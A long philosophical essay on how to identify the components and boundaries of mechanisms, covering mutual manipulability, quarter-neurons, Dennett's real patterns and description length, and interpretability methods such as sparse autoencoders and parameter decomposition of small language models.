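N = 2T

D = 3N

Here T is the strength of the tap, N is how fast the neuron fires and D is how far the worm backs up. A tap of strength 4 makes the neuron fire at 8 and the worm back up by 24. Someone who only watched could describe the same behaviour with N = 2T and D = 6T and predict it just as well.

Now a researcher silences the neuron, replacing the equation for N with N = 0, and taps as before. If D = 3N is correct, the worm will stay where it is, but under D = 6T it will still back up by 24. The worm stays put, so D = 6T no longer holds, even though the researcher changed only N. The watcher's pair of equations is therefore not modular, and it omits the fact that the tap works through the neuron.

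Nancy Cartwright objects that many real devices have causal laws that nobody can alter one at a time. One of her examples, in *Hunting Causes and Using Them* (2007), is the carburettor, which mixes air and fuel for an engine. In a much simplified form:

airflow = a × throttle opening

fuel supplied = b × airflow

Both a and b depend on the shape of the same chamber, so reshaping the chamber to change one law also changes the other. The carburettor still has causal laws. Cartwright concludes that modularity holds for some systems but is not a general mark of causal laws.

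A defender of Hausman and Woodward can reply that modularity requires only that someone could set a variable from outside, not that they could redesign the device one coefficient at a time. Pumping in fuel by hand would set the fuel supply regardless of the airflow, and the airflow would still depend on the throttle. Hausman and Woodward also hold that if no possible intervention could disrupt one relation without disrupting the other, the two equations don't describe distinct mechanisms.

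I think this is a good answer for the carburettor, but it has a cost as a general defence.

If a device seems to have two mechanisms but nobody can separate their laws, it will count as having one, so no device could be a counterexample to modularity. Modularity then works as a rule for drawing boundaries, which puts relations that can't vary separately into the same part. It doesn't guarantee that a particular system has more than one part.

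### Intervening on a whole

The tap, the neuron's firing and the distance are separate events, so each can cause the next. Mutual manipulability also requires intervening on the worm's whole reversal to see whether the neuron responds. This is odder because the neuron's firing is part of the reversal, not a separate event.

Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter argued in 2016 that no ideal intervention of this kind is possible. A whole can't change unless at least one of its parts does, just as the average mark in a class can't rise unless some pupil's mark does. Any intervention that changes the reversal therefore also changes some of its parts directly, not by way of the reversal. An intervention that directly changes both the supposed cause and the supposed effect is called fat-handed. Usually this is a practical fault that more precision would fix, as when a drug meant for one organ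 also affects another. Craver and colleagues point out that here the overlap is necessary, so more precision wouldn't help.

Romero (2015), in *Why there isn't inter-level causation in mechanisms*, argues that the criterion would make wholes cause their own parts, because on Woodward's theory one thing causes another if an ideal intervention on the first changes the second. Mechanists deny that wholes can cause their parts, because a cause has to be distinct from its effect. For example, the electrical pulse in a neuron begins with a rise in voltage, but the pulse doesn't cause that rise, because the rise is part of the pulse. Krickel (2018), in *Saving the Mutual Manipulability Account of Constitutive Relevance*, summarizes the charge as being that Craver was inconsistent, because he used a theory of causation to explain a relation that he said was not causal.

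### The 2021 revision

Neuroscientists do perform top-down experiments, and they seem to learn from them, so it would be surprising if the whole practice were incoherent. Harinen (2018), in *Mutual manipulability and causal inbetweenness*, accepted that these experiments are not ideal interventions on a whole and looked for components along the causal path from a phenomenon's input to its output. Craver and colleagues take a similar route. They treat the phenomenon as a process that runs from a starting condition, such as the tap, to a finishing condition, such as the worm's backward movement. Four results are together enough to show that an activity belongs to the mechanism:

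- When a researcher starts the process but blocks the activity, the outcome changes or doesn't occur.
- When she stimulates the activity, the outcome occurs.
- When she starts the process and the outcome occurs, the activity occurs too.
- The activity that she blocks or stimulates is of the same kind, and in an overlapping range, as the activity that she sees when the process runs normally.

Brushing the worm's head with a hair makes the ALML neuron fire faster, and forcing the neuron to fire extremely fast can kill it, but no hair ever makes it fire that fast. Without the matching requirement, someone might ignore the difference in rates and wrongly infer that the neuron's firing belongs to a mechanism by which hairs kill neurons.

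This version removes the incoherence because the researcher no longer has to intervene on the whole reversal. The researcher taps the head, and the tap comes before the neuron fires. Craver and colleagues conclude that belonging to a mechanism means lying causally between its start and its finish. They also drop the requirement that X be part of S. Some mechanisms, such as the erosion of a riverbank, have no well-defined object that contains them, so their boundary can follow the causal path instead of an object's outer surface.

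The revision also deals better with the heart. Even when the words are emotional, making someone's heart race won't by itself produce a completed word, so the heart fails the stimulation test. That doesn't exclude it, because Craver and colleagues present the four results as sufficient but not necessary, and they give two kinds of component that the tests miss. One kidney can regulate the concentration of the blood alone, so removing the other may make no measurable difference, a problem that also affects ablation in neural networks. And a bicycle's bottom bracket, the fitting in the frame that holds the pedal spindle, is part of what makes the bicycle go, though nobody can drive the bicycle by stimulating it.

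### Whether the revision can keep anything out

Baumgartner and Casini think the concession defeats the criterion's main purpose, which was to tell components from everything else. If passing the test shows that something belongs to a mechanism but failing it shows nothing, experiments can only add components. The two cite the debate over whether thinking extends beyond the body, where several philosophers have used the revised criterion as a neutral test. It might show that a wearable device is part of someone's cognitive process, but never that it isn't.

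The bicycle example also raises a problem about standing conditions, which must be in place for a causal path to work but don't lie on it. The bracket is one of these, because pedalling turns the spindle but leaves the bracket unchanged. If standing conditions count as components, then gravity, air temperature and the friction of the road seem to count too. A natural way to include the bracket but exclude gravity is to say that the bracket is part of the bicycle, but this requires knowing where the bicycle ends before running any experiment. The revision was meant to avoid relying on such a prior boundary. This is the most damaging of their objections for anyone who hopes that experiments alone will fix the boundary.

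They also argue that an activity can pass all four tests without carrying any influence from the input to the outcome. For example, a part might respond to the input only in warm conditions, where a second route produces the outcome anyway. In cold conditions, the part affects the outcome but does not respond to the input. A researcher who stimulated and blocked the part in the cold, but recorded from it in the warm, could get every required result. This problem is easier to fix, because she would catch the mistake if she ran all the experiments at one temperature and checked that the part's activity varied with the input.

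Baumgartner and Casini prefer a theory they call No De-Coupling, which bases its definition of a component on the fat-handedness problem. Since nobody can change a phenomenon without changing some of its components, they look for a set of the phenomenon's parts such that every cause of the phenomenon is also a cause of at least one member. The set must have no unnecessary members, and the link must hold however many further causes researchers take into account. A component is anything that belongs to at least one such set. Both kidneys then qualify, but the bracket doesn't because it is a standing condition.

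Unlike the 2021 criterion, this theory can exclude things as well as include them. Its conclusions are provisional, because someone may always find a new cause that breaks the link. Applying it also requires already knowing which things are parts of the phenomenon. Some readers will think the theory is wrong to leave out the bottom bracket.

### Quarter-neurons

Even if experiments settled which material belongs to a mechanism, we would still have to divide that material into parts. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, argues that the mechanists' standards don't determine how to do this.

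Franklin-Hall's example is a neuron that releases chemical messengers at one end when other messengers reach it at the other. In the textbook explanation, the arriving messengers open channels in the cell's membrane and sodium rushes in. The change in voltage opens more channels, and the effect travels along the cell until calcium enters at the far end and small sacs release their contents. Franklin-Hall then describes a rival model with four parts, each a chunk about a quarter of the neuron's length. The arriving messengers change the state of the nearest chunk, which changes the state of the next, and so on until the last chunk releases its messengers. Nothing in this model is false, and its causes come in the right order, but no neuroscientist would offer it as an explanation.

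According to Craver, researchers should be able to detect real components with independent kinds of device and use them to change other things, and the components should exist under normal conditions. Quarter-neurons do well on all three criteria, since ordinary laboratory instruments can measure their properties, a jolt to one affects the next, and every healthy neuron contains them.

Craver also wanted components to have stable properties. This looks more promising, but quarter-neurons have some stable properties too, and if we require the most stable parts available, we end up with the particles of basic physics. Franklin-Hall tries a compromise in which a part's relevant properties must last at least as long as conditions allow the whole neuron to work. Quarter-neurons also meet this condition, because although they change in many small ways as conditions vary, each keeps its capacity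 to pass the signal on as long as the neuron works. One could object that this capacity is an artificial property for a chunk of cell, but that requires an account of which properties are natural, which mechanists haven't supplied.

Mutual manipulability also fails to rule out quarter-neurons as components. Changing the input to one quarter can make the whole cell release its messengers. Damaging a quarter's ability to respond can damage the cell's ability to respond, and exposing the cell to messengers changes what each quarter does. Franklin-Hall was writing about the 2007 criterion, but the quarters seem to meet the 2021 version as well, since a researcher could block one, stimulate it, and record from it while the signal passes. They probably satisfy No De-Coupling too, because nothing can change the neuron's behaviour without changing at least one of its quarters, and the neuron needs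 all four.

Defining the right parts as those that competent scientists use, instead of looking for a principle, doesn't explain what makes those parts right. Franklin-Hall compares this to defining a species as whatever taxonomists call a species, which may pick out the right groups but doesn't explain what taxonomists are getting right.

A more substantial reply is that each quarter contains a lot of material that does nothing for the release of messengers. If a mechanism should include only what is relevant, we should remove this material, which would leave channels, ions and sacs instead of quarters. This helps, but it is hard to know where to stop. A channel is a large protein, and some of its atoms may make no difference to whether it opens. Removing those too leads towards an atom-by-atom account of the neuron, which Franklin-Hall counts as a different error, describing a system at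 the wrong level of detail.

### What a component is, and how biologists find one

In *The Components and Boundaries of Mechanisms*, Kaiser (2018) reviews the main criteria for components and finds limits in each. A visible edge such as a membrane often marks the boundary of an object but not of a mechanism. For example, the mechanism for muscle contraction includes messenger molecules outside the muscle fibre's membrane and excludes much of what lies inside it. Kaiser is also doubtful about Simon's comparison of interaction strengths, partly because someone has to choose the cut-off and partly because the comparison doesn't seem able to exclude background conditions or side effects.

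She nevertheless describes how realists can defend boundaries. The boundary depends on which phenomenon scientists choose to study, but a realist can hold that once they have specified the phenomenon fully enough, the world fixes which entities and activities are responsible for it. This is a reasonable answer to the worry that choosing a phenomenon makes every boundary arbitrary. It doesn't answer Franklin-Hall, because her two models explain the same phenomenon in the same cell but divide the cell differently. Specifying the release of messengers more precisely won't settle whether to divide the cell into channels or quarters.

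Kaiser also requires a component entity to take part in some activity, and observes that many components are fairly stable and turn up in more than one mechanism. Similar channel proteins work in many kinds of cell, while a quarter-neuron is of little use for understanding anything else. That is a good reason to prefer channel proteins, but it concerns how useful a part is across many explanations, which experiments on a single neuron couldn't reveal.

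Kaiser and Krickel consider systems that have no skin or membrane to suggest where their boundaries lie. In one experiment, people copy a pattern of coloured blocks, and their eyes move back and forth between the original and the copy. If the experimenter makes them stare at a fixed point, they do much worse. Making the pattern more complex should also change how their eyes move. Eye movements therefore look like part of the working memory system for this task, although they happen outside the brain.

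Without a requirement that components be parts of the system, however, mutual manipulability includes too much. Remembering something can set off an inner monologue, and talking can bring back memories, but the language system isn't part of the memory system. Kaiser and Krickel suggest replacing the parthood condition with the requirement that a system's parts interact more intensively with one another than with anything else. The combination is attractive because manipulation connects the parts to the phenomenon, while intensity helps to exclude neighbouring systems that merely exchange signals with those parts. Kaiser and Krickel leave open what "more intensively" should mean.

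Their second case shows how far the requirement has to be relaxed to fit biological practice. Ecologists study the niche of an individual animal, meaning everything that affects how many surviving offspring it has, including features of the animal itself. For a female fur seal choosing where to breed, the niche includes the availability of mates. Biologists leave out the competition among males that affects this availability, because they count only direct causes of changes in the female. They also consider only how intensively each factor interacts with her, not how the other factors interact with one another. These conventions are sensible for studying individual animals, but the same causal facts would support a wider niche.

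The combined criterion also concerns what goes inside the outer boundary, and four quarter-neurons interact intensively with one another. To reject them, we would have to apply Simon's comparison to the inside of each proposed part. This does count against the quarters, because ions cross the cut between two quarters as easily as they move anywhere else in the cell, whereas strong chemical bonds hold a channel protein together. But the comparison doesn't recover the whole textbook model either. That model also includes the concentrations of ions on each side of the membrane, and hardly anything holds the ions in a concentration together.

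## Boundaries fixed by the shortest accurate description

We can restate Kaiser's point about reusable components in terms of description length, since a textbook can describe a channel protein once and refer back to it for every other cell that has one. This idea leads to the view that a division is real to the extent that it lets us describe or predict a system more briefly.

### Patterns that save bits

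Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, approaches the question of whether beliefs really exist through pictures made of dots. One picture has ten rows of ninety dots. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, so the picture shows five black squares. Sending it dot by dot takes 900 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. The description "ten black, ten white, and so on" is far shorter. If nine dots have the wrong colour, the sender can add their positions at ten bits each and still use far fewer than 900 bits. More errors make the list of exceptions longer, until the message saves nothing. Dennett thinks it makes little sense to speak of a pattern beyond that point.

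On his account, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". People's eyes and training affect which patterns they notice. Expert chess players, for example, remember positions from real games far better than random arrangements of the same pieces, but the pattern in a real position exists even if a novice doesn't notice it.

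Dennett's main example of prediction is mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. A fixed rule updates every cell according to how many of its eight neighbours are on. A glider is an arrangement of five cells that reappears slightly further along the diagonal every four steps. Someone who knows this can predict where a glider will be without calculating the state of any cell, with a small risk that stray debris will break it up. The glider soon consists of entirely different cells, so its boundary doesn't enclose a fixed part of the grid. The boundary is still worth drawing because it saves so much calculation.

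### Twenty nodes

The same accounting can rank ways of dividing a system into parts. Suppose a network has twenty nodes in two groups of ten. Every node is linked to all the others in its own group and to none in the other group. There are 190 pairs of nodes, so listing which pairs are linked takes 190 bits. Alternatively, we can name the groups, say that nodes are linked within groups and not between them, and list any exceptions:

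length = bits to name the groups + bits to give the number of exceptions + bits to identify them

Assigning each node to one of the two groups takes one bit per node, or 20 bits. The number of exceptions could be anything from 0 to 190, so stating it takes about 8 bits. There are no exceptions here, so identifying them takes no further bits, and the total is about 28 bits.

Swapping one node from each group makes the description wrongly link each swapped node to nine others and wrongly separate it from another nine, giving 36 exceptions in all. Specifying which 36 of the 190 pairs are exceptions takes about 129 bits, so the total rises to about 157 bits. The table gives some other divisions for comparison.

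| Division | Exceptions | Total bits |
|---|---|---|
| None, with every pair listed | – | 190 |
| One group of twenty | 100 | 193 |
| The two groups | 0 | 28 |
| The two groups with one node from each swapped | 36 | 157 |
| Four groups of five, made by halving each group | 50 | 202 |

The calculation determines both the number of parts and their boundaries without anyone having to specify the purpose of the division. It also provides a cut-off that nobody has to choose, which Simon's comparison of interaction strengths lacked. If we alter ten of the pairs at random, the description using the two groups still takes only about 81 bits. With more than about 56 exceptions, it becomes longer than the plain list, and the groups are no longer worth naming.

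However, the swapped division takes 157 bits, which is less than 190, so Dennett's test also counts it as a real pattern, though a much poorer one. To locate the boundary, the test needs a way to discard a pattern when a better one makes it unnecessary.

### Patterns we can't do without

James Ladyman and Don Ross added such a requirement in a 2007 book that developed Dennett's idea into a general account of what exists. Ladyman writes in *Patterns All The Way Up* that, on this account, to exist is to be a real pattern, and a real pattern is one we can't do without in generalisations that predict and explain new cases. He adds that patterns depend on scale. The laws relating the pressure and volume of a gas describe a real pattern in a full container, but a few particles in a vast space don't behave like a gas.

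Ladyman also thinks the Game of Life is misleading in some respects. Gliders appear in only one kind of data, but he expects real objects to pass something like Wimsatt's test of robustness. So a short description of one data set isn't enough to establish that something is a part.

In *Real patterns and indispensability*, Suñé and Martínez explain the requirement that Ladyman and Ross added as a ban on redundancy. We should count a pattern as real only if ignoring it would leave our description of the data incomplete. They argue that the definition Ladyman and Ross gave doesn't enforce this ban, and they propose another, based on a standard measure of complexity. K(S) is the length of the shortest program that outputs the data S, and K(S|T) is the length of the shortest program that does so when it can also use T as an input. The amount that T contributes is the difference:

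information in T about S = K(S) − K(S|T)

Let T be the division of the twenty nodes into the two groups. A program given T needs almost nothing more to output the network, so adding the swapped division saves nothing. A ban on redundancy should therefore remove the swapped division.

McAllister is more pessimistic. He argues that neither Dennett's criterion nor Ladyman and Ross's separates real patterns from the rest, so if any pattern is real, all of them are. This is hard to accept for the twenty nodes, where the two divisions differ by 129 bits, but more plausible for noisy scientific data, in which many patterns coexist and several may shorten the description by about the same amount.

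The ban on redundancy can also allow more than one division. Imagine a company of 100 people in ten departments and ten offices, with one person for each combination of department and office. Two people know each other if they share either one. Recording whether each of the 4,950 pairs know each other takes 4,950 bits. Dividing the company by department reduces this to about 2,500, and so does dividing it by office. Using both divisions reduces it to about 680. Neither division is redundant, so the shortest description contains two sets of boundaries that cut across each other, like Wimsatt's maps of the fruit fly.

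### Shorter in which language?

The length of a description depends on the language it is written in. A critic could invent a language in which a single symbol stands for a particular random picture, which would give that picture a very short description. Dennett replies that a naming system has to be able to name every possible picture. There are so many pictures of 900 dots that the longest names would need 900 bits, as many as the dot-by-dot list. Suñé and Martínez mention a similar worry, that someone could rig a programming language so that any data set counts as compressible. They cite the answer that this bias is negligible if the language is simple enough.

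I think this deals with rigged languages but not with legitimate differences between useful ones. Suppose the twenty nodes form a ring, with each linked only to its two neighbours. Any division into two groups implies at least 90 links, and the ring has only 20, so there are at least 70 exceptions and the division doesn't shorten the description. Someone whose language has words only for clusters would conclude that the network has no worthwhile parts. But if the language also has a word for rings, they can describe the network by giving the order of the nodes, which takes about 56 bits. Programs that search for dense clusters failed to find the Krebs cycle, which biochemists had named long before.

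We can fix this by adding rings to the language and using a bit or two to say which kind of shape comes next. This works for any shape that somebody has thought of. But no general procedure finds the shortest program that produces some given data, so in practice we compare the descriptions we have. A division nobody has proposed yet may have a shorter description than the best of these.

### How much error to accept

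The calculation for the twenty nodes required a perfect copy of the network. Scientists usually accept some error in exchange for simplicity, and Dennett thinks this permits rival patterns. He imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on what comes next in a stream of data. Jones uses a simple pattern and allows for many mistakes. Brown uses a complicated pattern that also predicts some of what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer mistakes but has to work harder. If both make money, Dennett sees no reason to call either pattern an illusion.

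If we require a perfect copy, we can often decide between Jones's pattern and Brown's. Suppose Jones is wrong about a quarter of 900 dots and Brown about 5%. Identifying the exceptions takes about 725 bits for Jones and 254 for Brown, so Brown's pattern can be up to roughly 470 bits longer than Jones's and still give the shorter message. The tie Dennett describes comes mostly from letting each of them leave out the exceptions, or from considering the effort of making predictions as well as the message's length.

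Dennett's other case is harder to dismiss. Two people interpret the beliefs and desires of a woman called Ella. Their interpretations mostly agree but sometimes lead to different predictions about what she will do, and each interpreter is right on some of those occasions. If the two interpretations are about equally compact and have equally good long-run records, Dennett holds that no deeper fact makes one of them correct and that the choice between them is pragmatic. So Dennett, who introduced this test, didn't expect it always to identify a single best description.

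### Directions in a network's activity

The same questions come up when researchers divide a trained neural network into parts. For several years the most popular tool has been the sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that rewrites a layer's activity as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

activity ≈ c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + cₙdₙ

The d's are directions that stay fixed after training. The c's vary with the input, and most are zero at any one time. Training rewards the autoencoder for reproducing the activity accurately while using few directions. Researchers hope that each direction will correspond to something recognisable, such as punctuation.

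The researcher chooses n, the length of the list, and this choice affects which units appear. With a longer list, one direction for punctuation might be replaced by separate directions for commas and full stops, which is called feature splitting. Each input still uses only a few directions and is reproduced more accurately, so the change improves the score on the training objective. In the extreme case, every item in the training data could have its own direction, much like giving each of Dennett's pictures its own name. This looks like a short description only because the objective includes the number of directions used on each input but not the length of the description of the list itself.

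Bart Bussmann and others have argued that sparse autoencoders don't identify canonical units, meaning a single basic set of parts for analysis. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, give this as one reason to try another method. Because of feature splitting, a tidy set of directions is poor evidence that the network is divided in that way. The splitting doesn't prove that networks lack canonical units, though, because the training objective may be at fault.

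### Dividing the weights instead

Braun and colleagues, including the interpretability researcher Lee Sharkey, argue that a neuron-by-neuron account of a network is perfectly accurate but needlessly long. They write that it "fails to carve the network at its joints". Pluralists dispute this metaphor because they think a system can have several sets of joints. Braun and colleagues divide the network's weights instead. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that the weights are a natural place to look for mechanisms because they hold whatever the network has learned in training.

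Their method is called attribution-based parameter decomposition. It treats all the weights as one long list of numbers, θ, and looks for components of the same length that add up to it:

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

One neuron's weights may be split among many components, and one component may include weights from many neurons and layers. Training adjusts the components to reduce three penalties.

The first penalty is for unfaithfulness and grows with the gap between the sum of the components and the real weights. The second limits the number of components in use. For each batch of inputs, the program estimates how much each component affects the output, then runs the network with only the most influential ones. The penalty is the difference between the result and the original output. The third is for complexity and applies to components that span more layers, or read and write more directions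 of activity, than necessary. A component that keeps all three penalties low is a short description of what the network does on the inputs that use it.

Braun and colleagues tried this on small networks whose mechanisms they thought they knew. One network passes five inputs through a layer of only two neurons and then recovers them, which is possible because few of the inputs are active at once. The proposed mechanisms are five sets of weights, one for each input. The method found components that pointed in almost exactly the same directions as these, with an average similarity of 0.998 (1 is a perfect match). In a larger version, with 40 inputs and ten neurons, the average was 0.996. The components were only 89% and 94% of the proper size. Standard ways of factoring a table of weights could not have found the five mechanisms, because they return at most two components for the smaller network.

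This test is weaker than it seems. Braun and colleagues chose those sets of weights as the right answer partly because the sets are faithful and simple and each input uses only a few of them, so finding them shows that the training works, but not that these standards identify real parts.

Their second network is a better test because it computes 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons, so the functions cannot each have their own neuron, and the task specifies what the functions are. The method found components that each carried out one function. Removing half the components changed the output only slightly if the researchers kept those for the active inputs, but caused much larger errors if the removed half included them. Some components also carried out part of a second function, more often when the researchers spread the 50 neurons over two layers.

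The method was too costly for large networks, because every component was as big as the network itself. It was also sensitive to a number that the researcher had to guess in advance, namely how many components an input needs. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, removed both problems. They divided each table of weights into very simple pieces, each of which reads one direction of activity and writes one other. They then trained a function to predict how important each piece is on a given input, from 0 to 1, and multiplied the piece by a random number:

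multiplier = a random value between the predicted importance and 1

A piece with importance 1 stays whole, while a piece with importance 0 may shrink by any amount or vanish. The network's output must stay nearly the same despite this, and a penalty pushes the importances down. A piece therefore keeps a high importance only if removing it would noticeably change the output. This version recovered the known mechanisms in all the earlier toy networks, and in two harder ones that the original method could hardly handle.

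### A language model taken apart

The same group reported the first application to a whole language model in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026). They trained a transformer with four layers and 67 million parameters, which is tiny by commercial standards. They had a program choose some of the multipliers to do as much damage as possible, instead of choosing them all at random. This makes it harder for a piece to seem unimportant by luck. For example, two pieces that cancel each other can be removed together without harm but not separately, so the method should count both as important.

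The decomposition had room for 38,912 pieces and used about 10,000 of them. On average, the model needed 205 at each position in a text, about 2% of those in use. Some pieces had easily recognised roles, such as responding to the word "it" or to conjunctions like "and" and "but".

Many of the pieces crossed the boundaries drawn by engineers. In the layer that Bushnaq and colleagues studied most closely, every piece that controls where attention goes spanned more than one attention head. Most language models have a head that attends mainly to the previous word or fragment, and researchers often treat it as a unit. Here, one pair of pieces produced this behaviour in several heads. Removing one member of the pair greatly reduced attention to recent text, but removing any comparable piece made little difference.

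The most important result for the question of boundaries is that the number of parts barely changed when Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as much room for them. The number active at least once in a million words or fragments stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. In transcoders, relatives of sparse autoencoders that predict a layer's output from its input, the number of units used grew roughly in step with the number available. The count stayed stable in the decomposition because an invented, overly narrow part has to be harmless when it is partly switched on for other inputs, and it usually isn't. So with this method the number of parts seems to depend on the network and not on the room allowed, although a stable count is weaker evidence than finding the same parts every time.

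The description's accuracy is less impressive. With only the pieces that had some predicted importance, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 12% of its training. The supposedly unimportant pieces also mattered in the worst case. When a program searched for the most damaging way to remove them, the divergence from the original model's predictions (0 means no change) was 0.8 after 20 search steps and 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that the decomposition isn't robust to the longer search, though they doubt that complete robustness would be desirable.

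In the example of the twenty nodes, the groups and the exceptions were both measured in bits, so the arithmetic determined how much accuracy a simpler division was worth. Parameter decomposition instead adds up several penalties that have no common unit, and the researcher has to decide how heavily to weigh each. The 2025 paper on the stochastic method acknowledges this in a footnote. Different weightings could favour different divisions, so the method doesn't yet rank divisions in the impartial way that makes description length attractive. It also assumes that a network uses only some of its mechanisms on any one input, and it rewards components that fit this assumption.

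### Explanations already in the network

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) make the bolder claim that a trained network already contains an explanation of its own behaviour, which researchers can extract. Their argument is based on compression. Data from the world have structure, which means they can be compressed. A network that does well on new cases must have picked up some of that structure, and its internal computations are then the reason for its answers. If this is right, a researcher's explanation can match the one in the network or fail to match it.

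They call an explanation faithful in this sense if the intermediate values it gives closely match the network's activity at each layer. Matching only the final output is not enough, because a procedure with quite different intermediate steps could produce the same output.

However, their standard doesn't settle where the boundaries are. The neuron-by-neuron account that Braun and colleagues found too long matches the activity at every layer exactly, so we need a further criterion, such as brevity, to prefer any other account. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves deny that brevity is enough, since a zip file is shorter than the original but usually no easier to understand. They think the explanations worth having are compressions that people can understand, and they conjecture that networks learn procedures of this kind. If the conjecture is false for some network, the boundaries in its shortest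 accurate description may be real by Dennett's test but useless to anyone trying to understand the network.

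## Boundaries chosen for the inquirer's purpose

A division of a system can be accurate and brief but still not help answer a particular question. Perspectivists start from this point and think that inquirers choose among a system's possible divisions to suit their purposes.

### Each view of a system brings its own parts

The biologist Stuart Kauffman gave an early version of the idea in *Articulation of Parts Explanation in Biology and the Rational Search for them* (1971). He argued that scientists often reach hypotheses by reasonable steps rather than in a mysterious flash. On his account, a biologist starts from a view of what an organism is doing, which determines both what she tries to explain and what counts as a part. Something is a part if it and some of its effects fit together with the other parts to make the organism behave that way. A different view of what the organism is doing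 can lead to a different set of parts.

Someone explaining how the body walks will treat the whole thigh bone as one part, a lever that muscles pull on. Someone explaining how the body keeps the calcium in its blood steady will treat the mineral in all the bones as one part, a store that the body fills and draws on. These parts overlap, but the lever also includes marrow and the store also includes mineral in the skull. Because neither part contains the other, looking at the body in more or less detail won't turn one division into the other. Neither person is mistaken or would do better with the other's division.

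### Functions and the person who assigns them

Mechanists usually identify a part by its function in the whole, and a part can fail to perform its function. A heart attack counts as a malfunction because hearts are supposed to pump. But it is hard to find such a standard in causes and effects, since a damaged heart obeys the same physical laws as a healthy one.

Some philosophers look for the missing standard in history, so that the heart's function is whatever earlier hearts did that helped their owners survive and reproduce. In a draft titled *Mechanistic Hierarchy Realism and Function Perspectivalism*, the philosophers Joe Dewhurst and Alistair Isaac object that two hearts could then be identical in every part and still have different functions because their pasts differ. This is awkward for mechanists, who want to explain what a thing does by its parts and their organisation. Other philosophers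 appeal to goals that an organism has anyway, such as survival. Dewhurst and Isaac reply that this only moves the "supposed to" from the organ to the goal.

In a 2013 chapter, Craver holds that the world contains only causal relations, and that an inquirer assigns a function when she decides which of a part's effects matter to her explanation. The philosopher Robert Cummins had proposed something similar in 1975. On his account, the heart's function is pumping when we are explaining how the circulation transports food, oxygen and wastes, but it could be making a noise for a doctor with a stethoscope.

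If parts are identified by their functions, and the inquirer chooses the functions, then the parts seem to depend on the inquirer too. Craver is unclear about how far to take this. According to the draft, he writes at one point that his perspectivalism extends to mechanisms, but elsewhere he writes as if functions only guide our descriptions of an organisation that exists anyway. In *Levels*, he defends levels of mechanisms as "a metaphysical picture of how phenomena studied in the special sciences are constituted", which sounds firmly realist.

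Dewhurst and Isaac (2021), in *The Ups and Downs of Mechanism Realism*, argue that nobody can list the parts of a grandfather clock without assuming a function. Gears, weights and springs seem like the obvious parts, but one could also divide the clock into left and right halves, or into metal and wood. In their view, some of these divisions become relevant only once we assume a function, such as keeping time or holding a door open.

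The inquirer's purpose does not determine every boundary. Someone who had never heard of clocks could push on the pieces and find that each gear moves as a unit. A line down the middle of the clock would cut through several gears, and the two halves of each gear would still turn together. An inquirer can therefore use weak coupling to identify the gears before assigning them a function. The function determines which pieces are worth mentioning. Likewise, the clock's total weight hardly matters to someone who wants to know why it runs slow, though it would matter to someone who wants a doorstop.

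### Lines drawn across connections

Bechtel has a different reason for thinking that boundaries depend on researchers, which is that researchers impose them on systems whose connections extend further. In *Biological Mechanisms*, he describes some theorists in systems biology who would reject the whole mechanistic tradition and focus on whole systems. Bechtel takes the milder view that a boundary can be an idealisation, like a physicist's frictionless slope, and lead to good explanations even if nothing in nature exactly matches it.

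A simple model shows what this could look like. Imagine a very long row of cells in which the influence of one cell on another halves with every step between them. For any given cell, the nearest neighbour on one side contributes 1/2, the next contributes 1/4, and so on:

1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1

A researcher who ignores everything more than n cells away leaves out this share of the influence from each side:

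share left out = 1/2ⁿ

To leave out less than 10%, she has to include four cells on each side, and to leave out less than 1%, she has to include seven. If she is studying cell 50 and accepts the 10% limit, she will draw her boundary around cells 46 to 54. A colleague studying cell 53 by the same standard will draw his around cells 49 to 57. The two regions overlap, but neither contains the other, and the row has no gap where a single boundary would suit both researchers.

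The two researchers impose their boundaries in a legitimate sense, but they choose only which cell to study and how much error to accept. The speed at which influence fades then determines where the boundaries fall. If influence fell to a twentieth with every step, one cell on each side would be enough. Bechtel's claim is more convincing for systems like this row than for systems with a large gap in the strengths of their interactions, such as water.

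### Levels that cross

A realist could concede that outer boundaries are sometimes idealisations and still believe that a mechanism has one correct internal arrangement. Dewhurst and Isaac call this local hierarchy realism. On this view, once we specify a phenomenon, there is a fact about how to divide its mechanism and which parts belong at which level. For example, the circulatory system contains the heart, the heart contains chambers and valves, and the chamber walls contain muscle cells. The view is local because it covers one phenomenon in one place. It doesn't require all of nature to fall into layers, from particles up to societies, as Hilary Putnam and Paul Oppenheim proposed in 1958. Dewhurst and Isaac don't attribute the view to any philosopher, but they think it follows naturally from the way mechanists describe and draw mechanisms.

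The view is more demanding than it looks, because many mechanists, who deny that a whole and its parts can cause changes in each other, also hold that causes act only within a level. Dewhurst and Isaac turn this into an exact condition. The family of a thing x contains everything below it or above it in a chain of parts and wholes. The peers of x are x itself and everything that a chain of interactions connects to it, and together they form a level. For every x in the mechanism, local hierarchy realism requires that

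family of x ∩ peers of x = ∅

In words, nothing can be on the same level as x and also be a part of x or a whole that contains it.

Their counterexample comes from the brain. Neurons usually affect one another through synapses, but a group of active neurons also has an electromagnetic field, and the field can alter when a nearby neuron fires. Neuroscientists call this ephaptic coupling. Suppose neuron A sends chemical messengers to neuron B, and A also belongs to a group whose field acts on B. Then:

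- A and B are peers, because they interact through the synapse.
- The field and B are peers, because the field acts on B.
- A and the field are therefore peers, because a chain of interactions runs through B.
- A also belongs to the field's family, if the activity of A and its neighbours makes up the field.

So A is on the same level as the field and also below it, which the condition forbids.

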